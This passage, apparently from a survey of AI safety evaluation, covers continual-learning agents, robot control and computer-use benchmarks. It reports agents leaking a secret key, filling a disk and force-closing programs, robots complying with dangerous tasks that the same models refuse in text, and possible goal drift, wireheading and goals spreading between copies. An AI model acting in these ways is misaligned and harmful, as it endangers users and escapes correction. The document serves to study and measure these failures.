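*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) derives similar bounds for agents that attempt multi-step tasks and says the main risk of such certificates is that people will use them as unconditional safety claims. Published counts of zero can be hard to interpret even when the system does not keep learning. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined several from AI developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, and an Anthropic result counted tasks that the model could attempt 30 times. Neither count can simply serve as *n* in a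 formula for independent trials.

The rule of three also requires the developer to define a bad copy in advance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead bounds the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure that testing hasn't yet revealed. The method builds on the Good-Turing estimate, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If three kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 200 histories, the estimated chance that the next history will reveal a new kind is 3/200, however many other kinds have appeared repeatedly.

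Their own bound remains valid no matter how often the developer checks it, so testing can stop as soon as it falls below a chosen limit. The bound requires independent test inputs drawn from the mix expected in use, although an extension handles known differences between the test mix and the expected one. An output can be the record of an agent's whole interaction, so a developer could treat each simulated history as one output. Successive sessions with one learning copy wouldn't meet the bound's conditions, because the copy changes between sessions.

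### Small differences that grow

A predictor works only if similar copies with similar experiences go on to behave similarly. This fails in chaotic systems, where tiny differences in state grow exponentially. The usual example is weather, which meteorologists can't forecast far ahead because they can't measure the atmosphere accurately enough, even though they know the equations well.

If two states start a small distance *δ* apart, the distance after *K* steps is roughly

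*δ* e^(Λ*K*),

where Λ, the Lyapunov exponent, is the growth rate. When Λ is positive, the difference reaches full size (a distance of 1) after about ln(1/*δ*)/Λ steps. Suppose differences between two assistants double every session. A difference of one part in a thousand then fills the whole scale after about 10 sessions. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely gains the forecaster only another 10 sessions.

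Stored memory could plausibly behave like this. If an agent retrieves the three most relevant notes for each request, slightly different wording might change which note comes third. The agent then acts differently, saves a different note, and retrieves different notes next time. Randomness in the outputs wouldn't prevent this, as Pacchiardi and colleagues note, because random systems can also amplify small differences.

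Studies have found some evidence of such sensitivity inside language models. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) reports that changes as small as a computer's rounding errors either grow exponentially or die out within a model's early layers. In *Chaos in reason* (2026), two lines of reasoning produced the same words for a while after a tiny disturbance, then quickly diverged. Because text consists of discrete tokens, that study couldn't reliably estimate an overall growth rate. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) lists the growth rate of errors during text generation as an open problem, since nobody had measured it.

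These results concern the exact course a text takes. Two copies could write completely different notes and still refuse the same share of harmful requests. The experiments don't show whether small differences between copies also grow in their test results, which is what matters for safety.

Chaos is also a bigger problem for forecasting how one copy will change than for mapping how copies in general could change. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oxford on a given day next year, but the average rainfall there is fairly predictable. A developer might likewise be able to estimate how many copies will become careless without being able to predict which ones. The estimate would require enough representative histories, and users couldn't learn from it whether their own copy is safe.

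### Several stable end states

Mapping can miss some attractors, the states that a system settles into and then stays near, when a system has several. Each attractor has a basin, the set of starting points that lead to it, and if every history begins in the same basin, testers learn nothing about the others.

A simple model shows how a memory could create two such states. An assistant handles disputed refunds for a shop. For each request, it picks three past cases at random, does whatever it did in most of them, and saves the new case. If *s* is the share of saved cases in which it gave a refund, the chance of giving one now is

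*f*(*s*) = 3*s*²(1 − *s*) + *s*³ = 3*s*² − 2*s*³.

This chance is 35% at *s* = 0.4, which tends to lower the share, and 65% at *s* = 0.6, which tends to raise it. The assistant therefore drifts towards refusing everyone if the share starts below one half, and towards refunding everyone if it starts above.

Suppose the developer starts every simulated copy with 100 saved cases, 20 of them refunds. Nearly all the copies will become strict, and a developer who runs 200 histories could easily conclude that this is the only possible outcome. But a shop that had to refund 70 of its first 100 disputes after a faulty delivery would probably end up with an assistant that refunds everybody. In this model, small differences matter mainly when about half the saved cases are refunds, so a system can have several end states without being chaotic.

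Real customers might make the generous state harder to leave by giving high ratings for refunds. In the customer-service experiment by Shao and colleagues, the agent did learn to associate refunds with high ratings. Chance can help a system leave an end state, especially while its memory is still small.

Language models that talk to themselves settle into recognisable patterns. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), conversations between copies of one model ended in regions characteristic of that model. Conversations with the same opening ended in different regions when they used different models. The pattern held when the roles changed from opposing to neutral, and selected conversations ended in comparable regions across three random seeds.

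This is good evidence that end states exist. It is also mildly reassuring about how many there are, because each model tended to return to the same one. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (2026) tests how firmly a loop stays in its pattern when someone inserts text, and cites earlier work in which the prompt and the design of the loop led to quite different patterns. The models' weights stay the same in both studies, so neither study rules out that a system that learns for months could have several end states.

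### Why one bad history can outweigh many good ones

Testing a finite set of histories can reveal a path into a dangerous state, but it can't prove that no such path exists. That proof would require a guarantee about every possible state and sequence of inputs. The 200 clean histories support a claim about how common bad paths are among similar users, but not about an attacker, who will search for the unusual inputs that the simulation left out.

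One bad history in 200 raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from about 1.5% to 2.35%, but it gives the developer a specific failure to study and repair. The repaired assistant is a new system, so the developer should run new histories instead of carrying over the 199 good ones.

A bad history still needs checking, because the judge may have made a mistake or the simulated user may have done something no real person would do. Pacchiardi and colleagues say that one diverging pair of histories is enough to demonstrate chaos. That seems too simple, because language models choose words at random, so two copies will usually diverge even without chaos. To demonstrate chaos, a tester would have to give both copies the same random draws and show that a small initial difference grew exponentially.

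### Designs that would make testing easier

Pacchiardi and colleagues think both obstacles are avoidable and suggest that developers choose learning methods with this in mind. The cleanest option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same experience. If *F* is the update, then for some *c* below 1,

|*F*(*z*) − *F*(*z*′)| ≤ *c* |*z* − *z*′|.

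After *K* shared experiences, the distance between two copies is at most *c*^*K* times its original size. With *c* = 0.9, less than a tenth of the distance remains after 22 updates. This rules out chaos, and two copies given the same later inputs can't settle into different end states.

Contraction also makes the system forget. If a user mentions a peanut allergy once, the effect on the assistant's state shrinks at the same rate as any other difference. A fully contractive assistant could learn only from recent or repeated experience, which defeats much of the purpose of a long memory. If developers could separate the assistant's general tendencies from its stored facts, they might require contraction only in the tendencies.

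Changing what the system seeks out involves a similar trade-off. A curious system explores states that a test might otherwise miss, but its path is more sensitive to small differences. A system that tries to avoid surprises is steadier, but may settle into a state that is hard to escape.

Developers could also stop a copy from accumulating more experience than the predictor can handle. If forecasts are reliable for three months, the assistant might archive its memory and start afresh after that. Developers could also pause learning or restore an earlier state when a released copy becomes unpredictable.

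In *Implications of Continual Learning for LLM Agents*, a 2026 series of posts, Subramani, Arike and colleagues favour memories in plain language that people can edit and updates that people can undo. One of the posts, *angles of attack for continual learning safety*, also suggests running the release version alongside the updated one. The updated model writes the answer until its choices diverge too far from the release version's, and then the release version takes over.

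A limit of this kind could extend a release test to later versions. Let *P* and *Q* be the probabilities that the updated and release versions give to whole answers, and let *D* = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) be the divergence between them. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any behaviour differs between the two versions by at most √(*D*/2). If *D* never exceeds 0.02 for a given input, the chance of a refusal can't have changed by more than 10 percentage points. This guarantee is weak for rare harms, and such a tight limit would leave the assistant little room to use what it has learned. The post expresses uncertainty about whether the idea is among the most promising.

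### Objections to the proposal

Some critics may think that no general-purpose learning system can avoid both obstacles. Pacchiardi and colleagues accept that this is possible and reply that only experiments can settle the question. That is a fair reason to start testing today's memory systems, but it doesn't suggest that the tests will succeed. They also admit that their recommended designs are voluntary, so developers could ignore them.

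Another objection is that existing output filters are enough. The reply is that filters will still block obviously harmful answers but may miss newly learned abilities or detect them too late. This reply is plausible, but measuring how filters perform as a system learns would strengthen it.

The novelty of the mapping half of the proposal is also debatable, since developers already retrain models and attack them before release to see what they might do. Pacchiardi and colleagues agree that the aim is similar, but say that current practice ignores the experiences a particular copy will have. Mapping perhaps differs from current practice only in degree, while forecasting an individual copy's path is a clearer departure from it.

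Cost may be the more practical objection. In her *CoLLAS 2025 keynote*, Chan called for cheap, fast evaluations that developers can run often, and collecting 2 million answers for one release is slow and expensive. A developer could start with a short set of tests and run the full set only on copies whose scores begin to change, though this could miss changes that the short set doesn't measure.

### How an agent's goals might change

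The most serious problem a simulated history could reveal is a change in an agent's goals. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, from the series by Subramani and colleagues, describes three ways this might happen. All three are arguments about future systems, supported mostly by analogies and related experiments.

One problem is that developers lose control over what a model learns from after release. Before release, they can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour, but afterwards the model learns from the work it is given. The post compares this with people who become less honest about their time when they bill by the hour, or more manipulative when they work in sales. The closest commercial evidence is Cursor's Composer, which learned to issue invalid commands because Cursor discarded examples that contained them. However, learning this trick is not the same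 as acquiring a new goal.

Experiments on "emergent misalignment" come closer, because training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour made it behave badly in other areas too. But the researchers chose that data on purpose. As a remedy, the post suggests a little extra character training each day before the updated model goes back into use.

A commenter said the post should have covered wireheading, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The reply was that wireheading deserved a mention but was less central, because a model could also wirehead during ordinary training and an agent that learns in use needn't have access to its reward.

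An agent might also change its goals by thinking about them. An assistant told to be both helpful and harmless will meet cases where the two conflict, and might resolve them by ranking one above the other. It might also replace several values with a simpler one, as some people move from everyday morality to utilitarianism, the view that one should maximize welfare. A chatbot without memory loses such a conclusion when the session ends, but an agent that saves it will apply it again.

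*angles of attack for continual learning safety* gives weight to two counterarguments. Agents may reflect only on how to reach their goals without questioning the goals, or they may question their goals and keep them because their original training gave them good enough motives. To test this, the post proposes training a model to have different goals in different contexts, then putting it in a situation where all of them apply. It also proposes teaching a model that explorers had found a new kind of animal on the Pitcairn Islands, then checking whether the model begins to value that animal's life as it does other animals' lives.

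Finally, a goal could spread from one copy of an AI system to others through shared memories or weights. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* repeats an argument by the researcher Alex Mallen that goals involving long-term influence are especially likely to spread, because they give a copy a reason to pass them on. Chatbot personas already do something similar indirectly by persuading users to post prompts that recreate them elsewhere. Plain-language memory is safer in most other respects, but it could make it easier for goals to spread because an agent can copy a text file without access to the weights.

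Copies that learn in isolation can't reveal this kind of spread, so the developer would have to connect them during the simulation. Connected copies would no longer be independent, so running 200 assistants as 10 groups of 20, with a shared memory in each group, would give only 10 independent observations, as with the 10 scripts.

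## Testing actions instead of answers

Even a system with fixed weights and no memory can go further and further off course, because its actions change what it sees next.

Many robot and driving models learn by imitation. The developer records an expert doing a task, then trains a network to choose the action the expert took, given what the expert saw. The easiest test to run is an open-loop test, which measures how often the network's actions match the expert's on new recordings. It covers only the situations the expert got into. Experts rarely let a cup slip, so the recordings contain few examples of what to do when one slips.

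### How small errors grow

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell showed that an imitator's losses can grow with the square of the length of the task. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates the result. Let *H* be the number of steps and ε the chance that the imitator picks a different action from the expert's in a given situation. If *J* is the expected total reward, with at most one point per step, then up to a constant factor

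*J*(expert) − *J*(imitator) ≤ min{*H*, ε*H*²}.

The chance that the first mistake comes at step *t* is at most ε, and in the worst case that mistake spoils step *t* and all later ones. Adding up the possible losses gives ε(*H* + (*H* − 1) + … + 1), which is about ε*H*²/2 for a long task. The loss can't exceed *H*, because there are only *H* points to lose.

Suppose a robot arm has a 1% chance of making its first error at each step of a 100-step task, and never gets back on track afterwards. The share of flawless runs is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Step *t* goes wrong if the first error came at or before it, so the expected number of wrong steps is

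Σₜ₌₁¹⁰⁰ (1 − 0.99ᵗ) ≈ 37.

An open-loop test on an expert's recording would find about one wrong action in 100, or 99% accuracy. The effect of task length is clearer with a smaller error rate. At 0.1% per step, the arm makes about 5 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 19 in a 200-step task, so doubling the length nearly quadruples the errors.

The number of wrong steps depends heavily on how well the arm recovers from errors. If it has a 10% chance at each step of getting back on track after an error, the expected number of wrong steps in the first example falls from 37 to about 8, and with a 50% chance it falls to about 2. All three arms would get the same open-loop score.

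Training can teach a system to recover from its mistakes. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) describes methods in which the learner controls the system during training and an expert demonstrates what to do in the situations it reaches. The number of mistakes then grows roughly in proportion to the length of the task. But some mistakes, such as dropping a glass, can't be undone, and *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* shows that in the worst case, asking an expert for help during training is no better than plain imitation.

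### Driving on recordings and in simulation

In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found that driving software could do well on one of two kinds of test, open-loop or closed-loop, and badly on the other. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of real driving. The open-loop score measures how closely a planned path matches what the human driver did over the next eight seconds. In the closed-loop tests, the software drives for 15 seconds and loses points for collisions, leaving the road or making no progress. The other vehicles either repeat their recorded movements or react to the car. All scores run from 0 to 100.

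| Planner | Open loop | Closed loop, recorded traffic | Closed loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| Urban Driver | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| PDM-Open | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| PDM-Closed | 42 | 93 | 92 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Replay of the human's drive | 100 | 94 | 80 |

IDM, a rule more than 20 years old that keeps a safe distance from the car in front, came last in open-loop tests but beat every purely learned planner in closed-loop tests. In one scenario it lost open-loop points for taking a different lane from the human driver, although it stayed on the road throughout.

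PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, yet its only inputs are the centre line of its route and its own recent motion, so it cannot react to other vehicles. When it drove, its small errors accumulated, and in one scenario it left the road.

PDM-Hybrid shows that a planner's open-loop score can have little to do with how well it drives. It uses a small network to adjust the part of PDM-Closed's plan beyond the first two seconds. The simulated car follows only those first two seconds before it gets a new plan, so the adjustments don't affect how it drives. They raised the open-loop score from 42 to 84 and left both closed-loop scores unchanged.

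*Towards learning-based planning* (2024), by the team that created nuPlan, found the same split but warned that reacting traffic might favour IDM because a similar rule controls the other cars. This can't be the main explanation, since IDM scored almost as well when the other cars repeated their recorded movements, although its lead over PlanCNN shrank from five points to three.

PDM-Hybrid did well on both open-loop and closed-loop tests, but a tester can't assume that one score predicts the other, as the ContinualDrive experiments of 2026 also showed. Closed-loop scores depend on the simulator's accuracy.

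### Refusing in text and complying through a robot

Language models can now control robots directly, which lets researchers compare what a model agrees to say with what it agrees to do. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026) tested seven leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on five dangerous requests, given through several interfaces. One is to stab an object that turns out to be a baby doll. The others sound routine, such as putting a can on a burner when the can holds compressed air. The table gives the refusal rates for text and for a simulated two-armed robot.

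| What the model does | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Gives a user written instructions | 73% |
| Writes a plan as the robot's controller | 84% |
| Writes a program that moves the robot | 25% |
| Positions the grippers, using camera images | 19% |
| Does the same with a list of the objects | 18% |
| Sets the joint angles | 19% |

Six of the models also controlled a real robot. When positioning its grippers, they refused in 18% of 612 trials, close to the rate in simulation. Three of them also set its joint angles and refused in 41% of 252 trials, compared with 31% in simulation. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had refused every request in text, never refused on the real robot.

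The simulated robot refused no more often when the prompt listed the objects, so a failure to recognize them probably doesn't explain the difference. Recognition was a possible explanation because the text requests name a compressed-air can, while the robot's cameras only show a can. With the list, the models refused three requests, including the burner request, in 172 of 210 written plans and in none of the simulated trials. The list also identified a doll, which GPT-5.6 Sol refused to stab in every text sample but tried to stab in every simulated trial.

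On the real robot, where the models had no list, the most common problem was failing to identify an object. Both Sol models described the doll as something like a bag. In other cases, a model recognized the object but did not consider what would happen. Models agreed to use the burner in 174 real runs and never mentioned pressure, explosion or flammability in any of them, though the same models raise these dangers when asked in text. A tester who wants to fix the gap needs to separate poor perception from lost caution, because better cameras would help only with perception.

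Models sometimes refused more often when controlling the robot than in text. Both Claude models complied with all 20 text requests about stabbing the doll. On the real robot with gripper control, the two Claude models and the two other non-Sol models together refused 70 of 78 such trials. Many of these refusals were based on the possibility that the doll was a real infant. A model's text refusal rate therefore doesn't set an upper or lower limit on how often it will refuse to act.

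Only 12 of the 214 refusals on the real robot came after the task had begun, usually when a wrist camera showed the object up close. Models seem to check for danger at the start and rarely again. This would be a serious weakness in a kitchen, where a child can walk in during a task.

The study used five tasks with one wording each, and ran only five simulated trials per model for each task and robot interface. That is too little data to estimate how often robots in general will refuse. The study is much better evidence that the interface matters, because the models and tasks stayed the same when the interface changed.

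### Clumsy robots and safe ways to stop

*HazardArena* (2026) measures how often a robot completes dangerous tasks, not how often it refuses them. It tested π₀, a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions directly into movements. The tests on a real robot arm used five sets of tasks, each pairing safe instructions with a matching dangerous one. When trained only on safe tasks, the model completed 46.0% of the safe tasks and 39.6% of the dangerous ones. When examples of refusal were added to the training, it completed 47.4% of the safe tasks and 0.4% of the dangerous ones.

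As with the household agents in the memory experiments, failure can be mistaken for caution. The arm trained only on safe tasks completed the dangerous ones about 86% as often as the safe ones, so clumsiness explains most of its failures. *HazardArena* therefore warns against treating a low rate of completed harm as evidence of refusal. A clumsy robot that attempts everything looks safe by that rate but unsafe by Sun and colleagues' measure, so a tester should record whether each run ended in refusal, a failed attempt, a stop partway or completion.

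Refusal is also harder for a robot than for a chatbot. A chatbot can decline with a sentence, but a robot that has already picked up a bottle has to do something with it. *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* (2026) points out that dropping the bottle and holding it both prevent a forbidden placement but have different physical consequences. Its method, SAFI, trains the robot to keep holding the object. This is sensible for a bottle but could be wrong for something hot or leaking, so a test of stopping should include objects that the robot ought to put down.

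### What Google DeepMind reports about its robots

Developers have started to publish separate results for physical safety. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first ASIMOV benchmark, built from images of real scenes and hospital reports of injuries. It contains 500,000 situations and 3 million instructions, and the best alignment rate was 84.3%. The benchmark tests judgments about safety at a scale that physical trials couldn't match, but a robot with good judgment may still move unsafely.

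Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2, released in July 2026, divides the work between two models. Gemini Robotics ER 2 watches the scene, talks to people and plans, and a vision-language-action model carries out the movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, introduced a benchmark called ASIMOV-Agentic for the planner. It tests whether the planner refuses unsafe calls to the movement model, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks a person for help when it is unsure. This is closer to action than a quiz about hazards, but the planner can make the right call and the movement model can still knock someone's elbow. (Version 2 is no longer the newest, as *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists a Gemini Robotics 2.5.)

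Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, report that the planner halted a humanoid robot when a person was nearby and let it resume only once the area was clear. They also measured how well the planner identifies the moment an event occurs, such as when to stop pouring coffee. Its accuracy was 91.3%, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. If a robot pours 50 millilitres a second, stopping 0.96 seconds late would put 48 millilitres too much in the cup.

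Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), reports content safety and physical safety separately. In the developer's own results, the model complied with content policies about as well as its base model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, but was significantly better at following physical safety instructions and monitoring people. The content-policy results alone would not have shown this improvement. The card also forbids safety-critical uses such as healthcare and transport. *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, also from Google DeepMind, states that stopping when people approach "is not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Customers should treat this feature as an extra precaution, not a replacement for a physical barrier or an emergency stop.

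### Scoring agents that use a screen

The main benchmarks for agents that use a computer already run in closed loop, so much of the difficulty is in scoring. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), from the XLANG Lab at the University of Hong Kong, has 108 tasks, such as claiming travel expenses using receipts, emails and bank records. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. At the end of each task, software checks the computer's state against an average of 27 checkpoints.

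If *s*ᵢ is the share of the available credit that an agent earns on task *i*, its two scores over *N* tasks are

partial = (100/*N*) Σ *s*ᵢ

and

binary = (100/*N*) × (number of tasks with *s*ᵢ = 1).

An agent that earns 90% of the credit on every task has a partial score of 90 and a binary score of zero. Even rare errors make full completion unlikely when a task has many checkpoints. An agent with an independent 95% chance of passing each of a task's 27 checkpoints would fully complete the task only a quarter of the time.

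The best configuration on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, which used Claude Opus 4.8, had a binary score (full completion only) of 20.6% and a partial score of 54.8%. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 72.6% for the new model. That is a partial score, so it is closer to comparable with the 54.8% than with the 20.6%. The two partial scores still aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI used a later release of the benchmark and only the tasks that work without the internet, which *RSIAgent* (2026) counts as 82 of the 108.

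Even the two partial scores, 54.8% and 72.6%, aren't comparable, because OSWorld 2.0 advises comparing results only within one release. It is fairer to compare Astra with the other models in OpenAI's table, where Claude Opus 5 scored 70.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7%. Astra's binary score can't be worked out from its partial score.

Neither score measures whether the agent did damage along the way. One agent in the *OSWorld 2.0* tests uploaded a project to a code-sharing site and exposed a secret key stored in one of the project's files. Another saw that the disk had only 398 megabytes free and still downloaded 372 megabytes of audio, which filled the disk. The benchmark has eight checks for side effects like these, including damaged documents and changed permissions.

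The XLANG researchers also reviewed 216 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. In about a third of them, the agent bypassed the visible interface, for example by force-closing a program. The researchers count this as unsafe behaviour, which seems right when an agent ignores a warning about unsaved documents. But some users would be happy for an agent to use a hidden programming interface if that finished the job sooner, so the total probably overstates how many runs would worry them.

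OpenAI scores computer-use safety separately, using tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour. The misbehaviour rate was 2.4% for Astra, 11.5% for Claude Opus 5 and 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's rate fell to 4.3% with an automatic reviewer that OpenAI normally runs alongside the model in some products. Evaluators should therefore report results with and without such safeguards. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't easily check whether it favours OpenAI's models.

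Automatic scoring can also be wrong. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 runs that five older benchmarks had scored as failures. They found that the agent had done the task in 16 runs and that the task was broken in another seven, so 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. One task required the agent to report the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. The audit covered only recorded failures, so it doesn't measure how often a benchmark passes an agent that failed. That error matters more for safety because it could hide a harmful run.

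### What carries over from tests of text

Many methods for evaluating text also work for evaluating actions. Testers can pair dangerous requests with harmless ones, change one condition while keeping the model fixed, and compare automatic judges' ratings with people's. They can also use text to check cheaply, without a robot, whether a model can identify a pressurized can as an explosion risk.

A text refusal test is still valid evidence about the text a system produces, including a robot's answers to people who talk to it. But testers can't assume that the refusal rate will hold when the model controls motors or a mouse. A fixed list of inputs is also not enough, because the system's own actions create situations that the list may not include. To cover those, the tester can let the system act, save the situations it reaches, and ask an expert what it should have done in each.

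### What an action test should record

A transcript of the model's words leaves out most of what matters in an action test. The table lists what to add.

| Measure | Robot | Screen agent |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Delay from image to movement, and time to stop | Delay from screenshot to click, and total time |
| Force or reach | Speed, contact force and the space it can enter | Accounts, files and permissions it can use |
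| Side effects | Spills, damage and contact with people | Leaked data, lost files and programs left running |
| Reversibility | What a person can put back, and at what cost | What a person can undo, such as a deleted draft |
| Recovery | Share of faults it corrects, and how quickly | The same |

An agent can make the right decision and still fail because it acts too late. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, an advertisement keeps moving around the screen. The agent correctly finds the close button in a screenshot, but the button has moved by the time it clicks. Total time matters too. *cua-speedrun* (2026) compares agents on performance, time and cost, and cites a finding that agents take longer than people on the original OSWorld.

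For a robot, delay adds to stopping distance. If the robot moves at speed *v*, takes time τ to react and then slows at rate *a*, it travels

*v*τ + *v*²/(2*a*)

before it stops. At one metre per second, with a half-second delay and braking at two metres per second squared, that is 75 centimetres. At half the speed it is about 31 centimetres. A test that records only whether the robot stopped would treat the two as equal.

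Speed also affects how hard a robot hits. Kinetic energy is proportional to the square of speed, so an arm moving twice as fast carries four times as much energy. A robot's reach determines who or what it can hit. A screen agent's reach depends on its permissions. An agent that can read a bank statement is less dangerous than one that can also send money, even if both make the same mistakes.

To find side effects, the tester should save the state of the environment before and after each run, then look for changes the task didn't require. This comparison can miss temporary harm, such as a private file that was public for ten minutes. Dong and colleagues recommend logs with screenshots, tool responses, timestamps and state changes, so that someone can replay the run. A robot test also needs video and force readings.

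A side effect matters more when it is hard to reverse. If an agent moves a file to the wrong folder, someone can move it back in seconds, but an email can't be taken back once a customer has read it. Testers can measure reversibility by trying to restore the earlier state and recording how long that takes and what remains lost.

Ordinary runs may contain too few recoveries to measure, so evaluators can test recovery by causing faults on purpose, such as moving a cup during a lift or changing an instruction halfway through an expense claim. Error recovery and repair made up less than 7% of screen agents' activity on OSWorld 2.0, and some agents noticed a mistake but submitted the work anyway.

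## Choosing simulations, physical trials and sample sizes

Action tests can be run in a simulator or in the real world. A simulator can run thousands of trials overnight without hurting anyone, but its physics and images are approximations. Physical tests avoid those approximations, but they are usually small because someone has to reset the scene after every attempt, for example by putting a cup back. More trials make a small physical test more precise, but they can't correct the errors of a simulator that models friction inaccurately.

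### What a simulator has to get right

How accurate a simulator needs to be depends on what the tester wants from it. A developer choosing between two versions of a robot's software only needs the simulator to rank them correctly. A customer who asks how often the robot will drop a plate needs an accurate success rate. A safety tester needs the simulator to reproduce the failures that matter, such as a gripper closing on someone's hand. A simulator that predicts the average success rate well could still miss these failures.

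Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, focused on ranking policies, the trained networks that choose a robot's actions. They built SIMPLER, a set of simulated environments that imitate two common robot set-ups, and tested policies in it. To check the simulator, they ran the same policies on real robots and compared success rates.

Let *R*ᵢ be the real success rate of policy *i*, *S*ᵢ its simulated success rate, and *N* the number of policies. The Pearson correlation is

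*r* = Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*) / √[Σ(*R*ᵢ − *R̄*)² Σ(*S*ᵢ − *S̄*)²],

where *R̄* and *S̄* are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relationship. SIMPLER's other measure, the mean maximum rank violation, looks at each pair of policies that the simulator puts in the wrong order and takes the real gap between them. It keeps the largest such gap for each policy and averages them:

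MMRV = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ |*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| · *w*ᵢⱼ,

where *w*ᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator gets the order of *i* and *j* wrong, and 0 otherwise. A perfect ranking scores 0.

Suppose two simulators each swap one pair of policies.

| Policy | Real robot | Simulator A | Simulator B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Second | 75% | 55% | 5% |
| Third | 30% | 10% | 10% |

Simulator A misranks two policies that are almost equally good, so its MMRV is only 0.03. Simulator B ranks a good policy below a bad one, so its MMRV is 0.30. Spearman's correlation is 0.5 for both simulators because it uses only the order of the policies. Simulator A's Pearson correlation is 0.98 even though its success rates are 20 to 30 percentage points too low, so a high correlation doesn't justify quoting a simulated success rate to a customer.

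### How well SIMPLER predicts real robots

Over about 1,500 trials, SIMPLER's results agreed well with real performance. For six policies on three groups of tasks with one robot, the average correlation was 0.924 and the average MMRV was 0.056. Ranking the policies by an open-loop score did much worse, with a correlation of 0.308 and an MMRV of 0.375. In *AutoEval* (2025), a similar measure correlated negatively with real performance.

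Six policies are too few to measure a correlation precisely. On one group of tasks SIMPLER's correlation was 0.855, but with six points the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.14 to 0.98. Three of the six policies were also the same model at different stages of training, including the very beginning, and any decent simulator should distinguish a trained policy from an almost untrained one. Policies that perform similarly are a harder test, and *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) warns that Pearson correlation becomes unstable for them.

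*H2RBench* (2026) has only four methods per task, so it pools four tasks and computes the correlation over 16 method-task pairs. Pooling makes the correlation more stable but can overstate how well the simulator predicts physical results. If some tasks are easy and others hard in both simulation and physical trials, the pooled correlation will be high even if the simulator can't rank the methods correctly within any one task.

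Small visual details can greatly affect a policy's success rate. On one task in SIMPLER, the policy Octo-Base never succeeded with the simulated arm's original colours, but succeeded 29.3% of the time after the researchers matched them to the real arm. They then wrapped the real arm in gift paper and confirmed that Octo-Base was more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy, so the weakness found in simulation was real.

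*AutoEval* reports that one policy did very badly at putting a toy eggplant in a sink in the SIMPLER simulator but usually succeeded on the real robot. A simulator's flaws affect some policies more than others, so a correlation between simulated and real results measured on earlier policies may not hold for a new one.

### Generating the test as video

Building a physics simulator takes a lot of manual work, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to model. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the physics engine with Veo 2, Google DeepMind's video generator, further trained on robot recordings. The generator receives the views from four cameras and the policy's chosen movements, then produces the images the policy sees next, so the test is closed-loop.

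One study used a video system to predict how well eight versions of a policy would perform on five tasks for a two-armed robot, using 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Across the whole study, more than 1,600 real trials were run to check the predictions. The system ranked the versions accurately, but the success rates it predicted were lower than the real ones.

They also tested the best version with a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small or large soft toy added, or an unfamiliar object to pick up. The system correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the unfamiliar object most. Across these changes, the correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86 and the MMRV was 0.06, though the correlation is only a rough estimate because there were so few conditions.

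An image editor can add a hazard to the opening scene, which is the most useful part for safety testing. When the researchers told the robot to grab a red block quickly, the video showed its gripper touching a person's hand. When they told it to close a laptop, the video showed it shutting the lid on a pair of scissors. They then staged these scenes with real props, and the robot did the same things.

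This shows that some of the predicted dangers are real, but not how many dangers the video system misses. The low success rates in its videos could hide some of them, because a robot too clumsy to complete a harmful action can again look safe. The system is known to simulate contact with small objects poorly, and in one video a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. Each video also lasts only eight seconds, and people had to watch and score them. A tester can use a simulated accident as a reason to run a careful physical trial, but a set of videos without accidents is weaker evidence that the robot is safe.

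### Sharing physical trials between laboratories

A single laboratory can test a robot in only a few scenes. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) spreads the testing across seven universities with the same type of robot arm. An evaluator sets up any scene and task, runs two policies one after the other without knowing which is which, then records which one they prefer and a progress score for each. The scene must stay the same for both policies but can change completely for the next pair.

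To turn preferences into a ranking, one can give each policy an ability score θ and assume that

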